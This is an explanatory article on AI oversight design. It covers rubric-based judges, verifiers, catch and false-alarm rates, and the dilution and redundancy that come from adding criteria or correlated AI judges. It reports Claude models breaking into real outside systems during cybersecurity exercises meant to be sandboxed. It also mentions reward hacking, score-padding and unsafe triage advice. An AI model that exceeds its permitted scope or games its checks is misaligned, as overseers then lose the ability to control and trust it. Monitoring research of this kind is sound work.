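# Checking more of a model's behavior or only the relevant part: which gives better oversight

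## What it means to check more of a model's behavior

Checking an AI model means asking one question about a piece of its behavior and getting a verdict. The check may be a grading criterion, a software test, or a reviewer's look at one step of a long task. The judge, which applies the check, may be a person, a program, or very often another AI model. No judge can look at everything a widely used model does, so the model's overseers have to decide how many questions to ask, and about what. They can aim for coverage, which means checking as much as possible of the behavior or of the ways it could fail, or they can concentrate on the part relevant to the decision they need to make.

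### Who checks, and what for

Researchers who compare models need to score answers, and for open-ended questions they often use a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, write a rubric as a set of functions. Each function $g_k$ takes a prompt $P$ and a response $R$ and returns 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. With a weight $w_k \geq 0$ for each criterion, the score is

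$$f(P,R) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g_k(P,R),$$

and of two responses the judge prefers the one with the higher sum.

The same number can serve as a reward in training. The model produces answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Software teams check a change to their code to decide whether to accept it. SWE-Bench Verified imitates that decision with 500 real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. A model has to write a patch that resolves the issue and passes the maintainer's hidden tests (Kwok, Li et al., *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, 2026). Companies also check a model before they release it. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

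Unlike the other uses of checks, training moves the model toward whatever the checks reward, including things nobody meant to reward (reward hacking, which a later section covers). When a judge scores answers to compare two models, neither model changes, so someone can drop a poor criterion and score again. For example, a criterion might check whether a medical answer mentions seeing a doctor. In a model that never trained on this criterion, the mention may be a fair sign of caution. After long training on it, every answer may include the mention, and the criterion no longer separates careful answers from careless ones.

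Evidence that a check works for assessment does not show that it works for training. Kwok and colleagues tried one scoring method in both roles and measured the results separately. Using it to pick the best of five finished attempts at command-line tasks raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Using it as an extra reward in training on mathematics problems cut the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy by about a tenth.

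### An answer about chest pain

The sections that follow use one example. A person tells an assistant that their chest has felt tight for half an hour and asks whether to wait until morning. The assistant answers, and a judge grades the answer.

A short rubric has 4 criteria: the answer sends the person to emergency care, it contains no harmful advice, it names the symptoms that make the situation dangerous, and a frightened reader could follow it. A long rubric has those 4 and 12 more, on topics such as sympathy, length, layout, diet, smoking, sources and disclaimers. If all criteria have equal weight, an answer that meets every criterion except the one on emergency care scores 75% on the short rubric and 94% on the long one.

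Failures of this kind occur. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health assistant on 60 written cases in 16 versions each. Of the 960 responses, 64 concerned clear emergencies, and in 33 of those the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In an asthma case, the assistant identified an early sign of failing breathing in its explanation but still recommended the delay. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the hospital system behind the study, lists chest pain among the symptoms for which the investigators advise seeking medical care directly.

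The rate of 33 in 64 does not hold for assistants in general, or even for one set of cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the reference versions of the same emergencies. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D under the original instructions, 17% of responses recommended less than emergency care. When they answered patient-style messages in free text, 50% did, though all of those answers recommended same-day care, which the judges had to record under the letter for 24 to 48 hours. In an asthma case that the researchers wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words.

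More recent models do better on respiratory questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) reports that 4.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses and 13.3% of Grok 4.1's advised too little urgency. On the high-risk questions, the figures were 8% and 22%.

### Four ways of checking more

"Checking more" can mean applying more criteria to each response, reading more of one task's record, examining more cases, or using more judges. These require different resources and remove different errors.

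Checking more can mean adding criteria, as when the chest-pain rubric goes from 4 to 16. There is a good argument for adding some. To give a single overall score, a judge must combine many dimensions into one number. A yes-or-no verdict on one dimension is easier to give, which is why *Prosa* (2026), an evaluation built on real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, splits its scores. Kwok and colleagues measured the effect of splitting the question of whether an attempt at a task was correct into three criteria: whether it met the requirements, whether the output was in the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. An AI judge then compared successful attempts with failed ones. It ranked the successful attempt higher in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs with any one criterion and in 78.3% with all three. But all three criteria were parts of one relevant question, so the result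 is no evidence for adding 12 criteria on tone and layout.

Reading more of the record matters once a task has many steps. The person with chest pain may have mentioned a heart condition ten messages earlier, and a judge who sees only the last answer will miss it. For AI agents that operate a computer, the record can run to hundreds of screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a judge given every screenshot at once has difficulty finding the relevant ones, while a judge given only the last few may never see the decisive one. The paper's own system scores every screenshot against each criterion, then passes on only the most relevant for closer analysis, which takes more compute.

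The value of checking more cases depends on which cases are added. The ChatGPT Health test collected 960 responses, but the emergencies among them came from only two clinical scenarios, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The 16 versions of each case varied the patient's race and sex, reassurance from family, and obstacles to getting care, which added responses but no new emergencies. When Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, all 128 responses recommended sufficiently urgent care. Those 128 responses added more information about how the model handles emergencies than another hundred variations on the asthma case could have.

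More judges, or more verdicts from the same judge, average out noise. Averaging $K$ independent verdicts reduces the variance in proportion to $1/K$ but leaves any shared bias unchanged. Kwok and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 74.7% with one verdict to 77.5% with 16, with diminishing gains. Adding judges cannot improve the standard they apply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 difficult answers that two AI judges had already classified. The physician agreed with at least one AI judge every time about what the answer recommended, but the physician's own view of what the patient should do fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of the 15 cases.

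A gain from one of these is not evidence that the others would help. A hundred judges who apply a rubric without the emergency criterion will agree with one another and pass the dangerous answer. Applying an excellent rubric to ten thousand questions about the common cold will not reveal the dangerous answer either.

### Relevance to a decision

A check is relevant to the extent that its result should change the decision it is meant to inform. A rough test is to imagine the opposite result and see whether the decision would change. If an answer to the person with chest pain doesn't recommend emergency care, the assistant should not be allowed to give it, whereas a lack of bullet points should not affect that decision.

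Relevance is easy to confuse with closeness of topic. A criterion that checks whether an answer names heart attack as a possible cause is clearly about chest pain, but an answer can meet it and still tell the person to wait, much as ChatGPT Health named the warning sign in the asthma case. A criterion that checks whether the emergency number works in the person's country seems to be about localization, but whether the number works may determine whether help comes.

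Ease of checking is the other source of confusion, and probably the more common one, because easy checks are already available. A program can easily count words or find a disclaimer. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) notes that many organizations adopting AI have no evaluation staff and fall back on available tools, which rarely address the questions they care about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same tendency to favor easy measures, such as speed and token counts, and of scores that rise with superficial fluency or length.

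*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the reasoning behind a test as a chain that runs from a performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in the real setting, and finally to a decision. It also uses two threats to a test's validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick described in educational testing. A test can leave out part of what it should measure, as when a chest-pain rubric lacks the emergency criterion, or its scores can depend on something else, as when a rubric gives marks for length. Adding criteria can fix the omission, but it can equally make scores depend more on things the test isn't meant to measure.

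Which behavior is relevant also depends on the decision. A sympathetic tone should count for almost nothing in deciding whether an assistant is safe enough to answer questions about chest pain. But it may be the best remaining reason to choose one version over another when both tell everyone who asks about chest pain to go to hospital.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and informedness

Two rates describe how well a check separates bad behavior from good. The catch rate is the share of bad cases that it flags; the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, who calls them recall and fallout, subtracts one from the other to get informedness:

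$$\text{informedness} = \text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

Suppose a judge reads 200 answers about chest pain, 40 dangerous and 160 fine. It flags 32 of the dangerous ones and 16 of the fine ones. Its catch rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, so its informedness, the difference between the two, is 0.70. A judge that rejects all 200 answers has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its informedness is zero, the same as for a judge that approves everything or tosses a coin. A negative value means that the check flags good cases at a higher rate than bad ones.

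If a check rejects any answer that fails at least one criterion, adding a criterion never lowers the catch rate, because each criterion is another chance to reject. The catch rate alone is therefore no evidence that the check works. Whether informedness rises depends on how many good answers the new criterion also rejects.

Informedness does not depend on how common bad cases are, but the workload does. If the judge above reads 10,000 answers, of which 1% are dangerous, it flags 80 dangerous answers and 990 fine ones. More than nine in ten of its alarms are then false, although its informedness is still 0.70. Informedness also gives the catch rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, even when one kind of error does more harm. A missed emergency can kill someone, while a false alarm perhaps means an evening in a waiting room, so a hospital might reasonably prefer a judge with a 95% catch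 rate and 40% false alarms, even though its informedness is only 0.55.

Papers on verifiers often use "positive" in the opposite sense, to mean a finding that the agent succeeded. A false positive is then a failure that the judge missed rather than a false alarm. Rosset and colleagues use the term this way when they report false positive rates of at least 45% and at least 22% for two earlier systems and near zero for their own.

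### The case for each side

The argument for checking broadly is that any kind of problem could be hidden in behavior nobody has examined. A clear recent example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations during hacking exercises that were supposed to run in isolation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic noticed only when it went back over 141,006 evaluation runs. That review found three incidents but missed a fourth from January, which came to light in August. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

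The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first pass over those transcripts looked for signs of internet access, so despite the size of the search, the result is reassuring only about failures that leave such signs.

However, checking irrelevant behavior takes attention away from what matters. Rosset and colleagues found that rubrics written by AI models often include requirements the task never stated, which lowers the scores of agents that completed the task. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, pick the better of two responses. It was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric, 42.9% with a rubric that a model had written from the prompt alone, and 66.8% with a rubric whose writer had seen sample responses.

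## Working out whether an extra check is worth adding

GPT-4o judged less accurately with a badly made rubric than with none. Two well-known results, one from statistics and one from economics, show that extra information is at worst harmless, but only under assumptions that real checks often break.

### Why more information should not hurt

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" for any observation whose outcome depends on an unknown state of the world. A check on an answer is an experiment in this sense, where the unknown state is whether the answer is good or bad. One experiment is more informative than another if a person who sees its outcome can do at least as well in any decision as a person who sees the other outcome. This holds whenever the first person can simulate the other outcome by adding randomness to their own.

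Two checks are at least as good as one, because anyone who sees both verdicts can ignore one of them. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that an observer can always throw information away but cannot restore what is missing.

Whether one check is better than another often has no general answer. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with only two states, here good and bad answers, checks can be compared by two kinds of error, missed bad answers and false alarms. The judge of chest-pain answers that catches 80% of bad answers raises false alarms on 10% of good ones, while the cautious judge catches 95% and raises false alarms on 40%. If a hospital with only the 80% judge also rejected a third of the approved answers at random, false alarms would rise to 40% but the catch rate would rise only to 87%. If a hospital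 with only the cautious judge ignored three in four of its alarms at random, false alarms would fall to 10% but the catch rate would fall to 24%. Neither adjustment matches the other judge's catch rate, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

The result from economics concerns an owner who pays for work without seeing how hard anyone works. In Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, the owner sees a payoff $x$ and wonders whether to let pay depend on a second signal $y$ as well. The signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort $a$ that $x$ does not already carry. It is worthless when the joint density splits into

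$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x;a),$$

because effort then affects only the part that $x$ already reveals.

In burglary insurance, for example, suppose that good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. Once the insurer knows that a break-in happened, it learns nothing more about the locks from the size of the loss, so the customer should pay a fixed deductible whatever the damage. But noise alone never makes a signal worthless. Holmström (2016) argues in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that even a very noisy signal should have a small influence on pay.

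### What the argument assumes

The argument that any informative check is worth adding assumes that checks are free. Holmström stated that condition in 1979 and added that his theorem doesn't establish how valuable a signal is. The value may be tiny, while a physician's time or a long run of a large model is expensive. A check that costs money is worth adding only if its value exceeds its price.

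It also assumes that whoever combines the signals gives each one the right weight. Holmström noted that an informative signal may fail to improve a contract if, for administrative reasons, the parties consider only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones. A rubric that awards one point per criterion is severely limited in this way, because it gives every criterion the same weight. Most of the harm described in the rest of this section comes from weighting signals wrongly.

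A third assumption is that the judge can make full use of everything it is given. Blackwell's decision maker responds optimally to every outcome, but an AI judge given 16 criteria or several hundred screenshots may handle the important one worse than if it had been given that one alone. No formula gives the size of that loss, so someone has to measure it by running the judge on the same cases with and without the extra material.

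Finally, the check must not change the behavior it examines. In Blackwell's setting, observing the state of the world doesn't alter it. Holmström's worker does react to being checked, but the owner foresees the reaction and designs the pay around it. Holmström's 1979 proof considers only small changes in effort, a simplification called the "first-order approach", but *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) supplies a condition that covers large changes too. A model being trained on a rubric reacts in ways that nobody designed around. For instance, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that models add material because scores that sum up points reward it.

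### Signal and noise in a weighted score

We can see what wrong weights do in a simple model where a response is either good ($Y=+1$) or bad ($Y=-1$), and each of $m$ checks returns $+1$ for a pass or $-1$ for a fail. Check $k$ has edge $\mu_k$ if its average verdict is $+\mu_k$ on good responses and $-\mu_k$ on bad ones. A check with an edge of 0.3 is right 65% of the time, and one with an edge of 0 is right half the time. For a check that errs equally often on good and bad responses, the edge equals its informedness. The check with edge 0.3 has a catch rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 35%.

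Each verdict is then signal plus error, $\mu_k Y + Z_k$, where the error $Z_k$ averages zero. With weights $w_k$, the total score is

$$S = (w\cdot\mu)\,Y + w\cdot Z .$$

The judge accepts the response if $S$ is above zero. A good response gets a wrong verdict when the combined error $w\cdot Z$ is so negative that it cancels the combined signal $w\cdot\mu$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors, which holds their variances and how they move together, the combined error has variance $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. What counts is the size of the signal relative to that noise:

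$$R = \frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}.$$

Doubling every weight leaves $R$ unchanged, as it should.

Shen and colleagues, whose $Y$ records which of two responses is better, turn this ratio into a limit on the error rate. Write $a$ for the signal $w\cdot\mu$ and $V$ for the noise variance. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$P(w\cdot Z \le -a) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda a}\,E\!\left[e^{-\lambda\, w\cdot Z}\right] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 V - \lambda a\right).$$

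The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = a/V$, which gives

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}R\right).$$

The bound assumes that every check has a positive edge, though the algebra needs only a positive total $w\cdot\mu$, so it still works if a few checks are useless. It also assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian with $V$ as the "variance proxy", which roughly means that large combined errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $V$. If the amount of noise differs between good and bad responses, the smaller of the two ratios applies.

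The bound is loose. At $R = 0.36$ it allows an error rate of 84%, and it drops below the 50% expected from guessing at random only once $R$ passes 1.39. If the combined error is close to normally distributed, the error rate is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $-\sqrt{R}$, which is 27% at $R = 0.36$. The ratio is therefore better for comparing two sets of checks than for predicting how often either will be wrong.

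### Dilution

Suppose that each of the four criteria in the short chest-pain rubric has an edge of 0.3, with independent errors of variance 1. (A pass-or-fail verdict has a variance slightly below 1, but the round number does no harm.) With equal weights the signal is $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$ and the noise variance is 4, so

$$R = \frac{1.2^2}{4} = 0.36.$$

If we add the 12 criteria on sympathy, layout, disclaimers and the rest, and none of them helps to tell a safe answer from a dangerous one, the signal is still 1.2 but the noise variance is 16, and $R$ falls to 0.09. If each of the 12 has a small edge of 0.1 instead, the signal doubles to 2.4 and $R$ is $5.76/16 = 0.36$, the same as without them, even though each check carries real information.

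The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If errors are independent and have equal variance, each check is weighted by its edge, and $R$ becomes the sum of the squared edges. The 12 useless criteria then get zero weight and don't lower $R$, while the 12 weak ones get a third of the weight of the good ones and raise $R$ to 0.48, so Holmström's principle holds again under ideal weights.

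| Checks in the score | Weights | $R$ | Error rate if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of edge 0.3 | equal | 0.36 | 27% |
| the same 4 and 12 of edge 0 | equal | 0.09 | 38% |
| the same 4 and 12 of edge 0 | 12 at quarter weight | 0.30 | 29% |
| the same 4 and 12 of edge 0 | ideal | 0.36 | 27% |
| the same 4 and 12 of edge 0.1 | equal | 0.36 | 27% |
| the same 4 and 12 of edge 0.1 | ideal | 0.48 | 24% |

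Even a crude reduction in weight removes most of the damage, as the quarter-weight row shows. This helps because an overseer can't set ideal weights without knowing the edges. An edge estimated from 200 labelled cases has a standard error of about 0.07, so a useless check can easily look like a weak one. If an overseer uses those 200 cases to fit weights to all 16 checks, and 12 of the checks are useless, $R$ is roughly 0.30, compared with 0.36 from adding up only the four good checks. With 2,000 cases the loss almost disappears.

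How good does one more check have to be? Let the present score add up $k$ checks with average edge $\bar\mu$, again independent and with equal weights, so that $R = k\bar\mu^2$. A new check of edge $e$ at the same weight changes the ratio to $(k\bar\mu + e)^2/(k+1)$. This is an improvement if

$$e > \bar\mu\left(\sqrt{k(k+1)} - k\right).$$

The term in brackets is 0.41 for one existing check, 0.47 for four and 0.49 for 16, and it approaches one half as the number of checks grows. So to be worth adding, a check needs at least about half the average edge of the checks already in the score. For the chest-pain rubric, the threshold is an edge of 0.14, which means being right 57% of the time.

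The threshold applies to adding a single check. Adding many weak checks can in principle raise $R$ even with equal weights. If the overseer adds checks of edge 0.1 one by one to the original four, $R$ falls from 0.36 to 0.32 after four additions, then rises, returning to 0.36 at the twelfth and reaching 0.43 at the twentieth. This gain depends on the checks having independent errors, which is rare.

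Psychologists who study hiring have found the same problem in test batteries. Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity*, examined adding a second valid test to a first. The second test may improve prediction when the weights are fitted by regression, but with equal weights the gain can vanish, and the two tests together can predict job performance less well than the first alone. Murphy (2019), in *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity*, extended this result to many other imperfect weightings and found that the effect depends on the trade-off between the tests' validity and their correlation with each other. Dilution is therefore an old and general problem, though neither article concerns AI judges.

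### Redundancy

Correlation makes the noise harder to average away. If $k$ checks have the same edge $\mu$, errors of variance 1, and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors of each pair, the variance of their sum is $k + k(k-1)\rho$. The signal is $k\mu$, so

$$R = \frac{k\mu^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $\mu^2/\rho$ but never exceeds it. With an edge of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.2, four checks give 0.23, 16 give 0.36 and 100 give 0.43, against a limit of 0.45. Changing the weights cannot improve these results, because equal weights are already optimal when the checks have identical edges and correlations.

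A new check also needs a larger edge to be worth adding when the checks' errors are correlated. If the errors of the four chest-pain criteria and a fifth candidate all correlate at 0.2, the break-even edge rises from 0.14 to 0.22, about three quarters of the current average. Even an exact copy of a good check can do harm. Duplicating one of the four independent criteria raises the signal to 1.5, but it also raises the noise variance to 7 because the copied error counts twice, so $R$ drops from 0.36 to 0.32. A rubric with both "tells the person to call an ambulance" and "recommends emergency transport" may have this problem.

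Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be very low. If every pair of sources has the same positive correlation $\rho$, then $k$ sources are worth $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$ however many sources are added.

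Measurements on AI judges fit this well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could have been worth more than about 2.6. Five judges were already worth 90% as much as all nine. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

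The panel also scored about the same as the best single judge on that dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on a second one (77.7% against 84.2%). Kohli tried established methods for weighting the votes, some with access to the correct answers, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Stronger judges can still repeat each other's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their correlation was 0.56, which made them worth only 1.4. Their majority vote was still more accurate, at 93.3%, than that of a mixed panel of 11 judges worth 3.8 independent ones, at 91.5%.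 The effective number of judges measures how much errors repeat, so a panel of accurate judges with shared errors can beat a diverse panel that contains poor ones.

Shared errors matter more for claims of statistical certainty. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad responses on sets of 100 pairs, counting each of the 1,000 votes as a separate observation. In up to 28% of the comparisons, this made a difference look significant when it was not significant with one observation per pair. They also found that a single average correlation can mislead, because when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation may fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

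Overseers can estimate correlations between verdicts without knowing which responses are good. Shen and colleagues use these estimates to set weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The formula in effect removes the overlap between checks and then treats them equally. This is a sensible way to handle redundancy when nobody has labels, but it doesn't prevent dilution. If errors are independent with equal variance, the formula gives equal weights, and the 12 useless criteria lower $R$ to 0.09 as before. Someone has to compare a check's verdicts with the truth to find out that it has no edge.

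A check with no edge deserves weight only if its error is correlated with another check's error. Suppose a judge tends to rate long answers as clear, whether or not they are. A criterion on length has no edge, but it reveals part of the error in the clarity criterion, and the overseer can subtract that part. With an edge of 0.3 for clarity, 0 for length and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best combination raises $R$ from 0.09 to 0.12. Holmström describes the same effect in pay, where information about outside conditions helps to filter luck out of a worker's results. An equal-weight rubric that awards a point for length adds to the error in the clarity score instead of subtracting from it.

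### Averaging or rejecting on any failure

All of this assumes that scores are added together, which is a poor way to treat a fault that should decide the result on its own. The dangerous chest-pain answer loses a quarter of its score under the short rubric but only a sixteenth under the long one, so a pass mark of 90% would stop it only under the short rubric. The overseer would have to give the emergency criterion a weight of 5 to keep it at a quarter of the total alongside 15 others with a weight of 1 each.

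The alternative is to reject a response if it fails any check. The fatal fault then counts fully, however many other criteria there are, but so does every false alarm. If each of $k$ checks wrongly flags 2% of good responses and these errors are independent, the share of good responses that the whole set rejects is

$$1 - 0.98^{k}.$$

If each check wrongly flags 2% of good responses, the checks err independently, and any flag leads to rejection, then five checks reject 9.6% of good responses, 16 reject 28% and 40 reject 55%. Keeping the total at 5% with 40 independent checks would require a false-alarm rate of only 0.13% for each. At the same 2% rate, 40 checks would reject 80% of good responses if they never flagged the same one, but only 2% if they always flagged the same ones. Redundancy between checks therefore reduces wrongful rejections here, although it is a drawback when results are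 averaged.

The catch rate can rise even when extra checks make oversight worse. Suppose one check catches 80% of dangerous answers, and each further check flags 2% of all answers at random. With 40 checks in total, the catch rate rises to 91%, but only because the added checks flag some dangerous answers by chance. Informedness, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, falls from 0.78 to 0.35. Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues found a related loss in hiring when employers require applicants to pass each of a series of tests.

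For many tasks, it is better to let a few checks reject an answer on their own and combine the rest into a weighted score. In the chest-pain rubric, an answer would be rejected if it failed either the criterion on emergency care or the one on harmful advice. If each has a 2% false-alarm rate, together they would wrongly reject about 4% of good answers. The criteria on clarity and tone could then help to choose among the answers that pass, where a mistake matters less.

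### The order of calculation

Someone deciding whether to add an extra check can start with the questions that need no data and stop as soon as one answer is enough to decide.

1. Write down the decision, the share of cases that are bad, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If no verdict from the new check would change the decision, leave it out.
2. Decide whether the fault is fatal. If it is, the check should be able to reject alone. Otherwise it belongs in the score.
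3. Look for overlap. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests removing a criterion on paper and asking whether anything changes except the allocation of points. Dependence alone is not overlap, since code that compiles can still fail its tests.
4. Run the check on labelled cases, including enough bad ones. About 400 cases, half of them bad, will usually distinguish an edge of 0.14 from zero. Rare failures call for a different way of finding cases, which a later section covers.
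5. For a score, calculate $R$ with and without the new check, using the weights that the score will really have. Without reliable estimates of the correlations, require well over half the average edge.
6. Convert the change in errors into costs, and subtract the price of running the check.

For a check that can reject alone, the last step is short. Let the present checks have catch rate $C$ and false-alarm rate $F$, and let a share $p$ of all cases be bad. Among the cases that the present checks let through, suppose the new one flags a share $c$ of the bad ones and $f$ of the good ones. Measuring $c$ and $f$ on those cases, and not on all cases, takes care of redundancy. The new check is worth adding if

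$$p(1-C)\,c\,L_{\text{miss}} \;>\; (1-p)(1-F)\,f\,L_{\text{false}} + q,$$

where $L_{\text{miss}}$ and $L_{\text{false}}$ are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm, and $q$ is the price of the check per case.

If the earlier judge, with its 80% catch rate and 10% false alarm rate, reviews 10,000 answers of which 100 are dangerous, it misses 20 dangerous answers and approves 8,910 good ones. A new check that flags half of the missed answers and 2% of the approved good ones would stop 10 more dangerous answers and raise 178 more false alarms. The check is worth adding if a missed emergency is at least 18 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, or more once the cost of running the check is included. That is easy to accept for heart attacks, but it would be absurd for a check that catches clumsy wording at the same rates.

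The pass mark for a weighted score should also depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the score's errors are normally distributed and equally noisy for good and bad responses, a pass mark halfway between the two average scores is right only when a miss is as many times worse than a false alarm as there are good responses for each bad one. When 1% of responses are bad, that means a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The pass mark should be higher if a miss is worse than that, and lower if it is less bad. An overseer who compares two sets of checks at an arbitrary pass mark may reject a useful check only because the pass mark was badly placed.

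An informative check that is too expensive to run every time may still be worth running sometimes. Holmström observed that looking at the second signal only when the first is bad enough, or only at random, can save more in cost than it loses in information. A physician checking answers about chest pain might read only those that advise less than emergency care. That rule would miss an answer that recommends an ambulance but also gives some other dangerous instruction, so the physician would also have to read a random sample of the rest.

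## Writing a grading rubric: how many criteria, and which

The calculation for one extra check assumes the check already exists, but a rubric's author starts with only a question and has to come up with the criteria. Shen and colleagues automated this work with Recursive Rubric Decomposition, in which an AI model writes and revises the criteria before a judge applies them. A human author would go through much the same steps: propose criteria, split the broad ones, drop those that favor worse answers, drop duplicates, set weights, and test the rubric on pairs of answers not used to write it.

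### Proposing criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets four requirements for a rubric. It should rest on expert knowledge, from a human expert or a good reference answer. It should cover the different dimensions of quality, including common or dangerous mistakes ("pitfalls"). It should make clear which criteria matter more. Each criterion should also be self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without looking anything up. Covering many dimensions makes a rubric longer, and ranking the criteria by importance is supposed to keep the minor ones from outweighing the major ones.

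One of their medical rubrics is for a question that gives the blood values of a patient with severe acidosis (blood that is too acidic) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis all at once is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are using the formula correctly and recommending the safe dose. The others cover the reason for a partial correction, the calculation steps, the patient's data, the meaning of one blood value and the danger of overcorrection.

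In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. With those weights, an answer that gets the safe dose wrong but meets every other criterion keeps 81% of the score, even though the rubric covers the topic well and ranks its criteria sensibly.

The sample answers a model sees while writing a rubric strongly affect how well the rubric works. Shen and colleagues showed the model eight sample answers to each question, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then tested the rubrics on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, each made up of GPT-4o answers to a hard question about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. Using rubrics written with samples from both models, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 73.3% of pairs. The figure was 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone and 62.3% with samples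 from GPT-4o alone. Replacing Gemini with a small Llama model gave 60.3%.

Part of this gain probably comes from the stronger model's knowledge of the subject. Most JudgeBench questions have a right answer, and a stronger model finds it more often. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question directly, but one published rubric, for a legal question about whether evidence of a man's dishonesty is admissible, states the exception that determines the correct option, so a judge using it no longer needs to know the law. This is a good reason to show the rubric's author strong answers, but it also makes the result weaker evidence about how to write criteria than it seems.

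Criteria written from the question alone may still help, even though they made GPT-4o less accurate than it was without a rubric. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write weighted criteria before any answers existed. They asked for criteria that overlap little, that a judge can apply one at a time, and that still separate answers when all of them are acceptable. A program checked exact constraints such as word limits, and a judge also gave each answer an overall score to catch what separate criteria miss. On RewardBench v2, a test of how well judges rank answers, this combination raised the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 66.3 to 78.1 and the stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's from 80.0 to 85.1. The gain can't be credited to the criteria alone, because a stronger model wrote them and the program's checks and the overall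 score could make up for gaps in them.

### Splitting broad criteria

A criterion that nearly every answer meets doesn't help rank them. In Recursive Rubric Decomposition, whenever more than two of the eight sample answers meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones. The average rubric on JudgeBench grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round. The process stopped earlier for simple questions than for complicated ones.

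Splitting criteria made the rubric for the legal question easier to apply. The first version had six criteria, including that the answer "correctly considers the legal elements" of the claim, which a judge without legal training cannot apply. The final version names the four things the plaintiff has to prove. It has ten criteria, and several of the new ones replace a vague demand with something a judge can look for.

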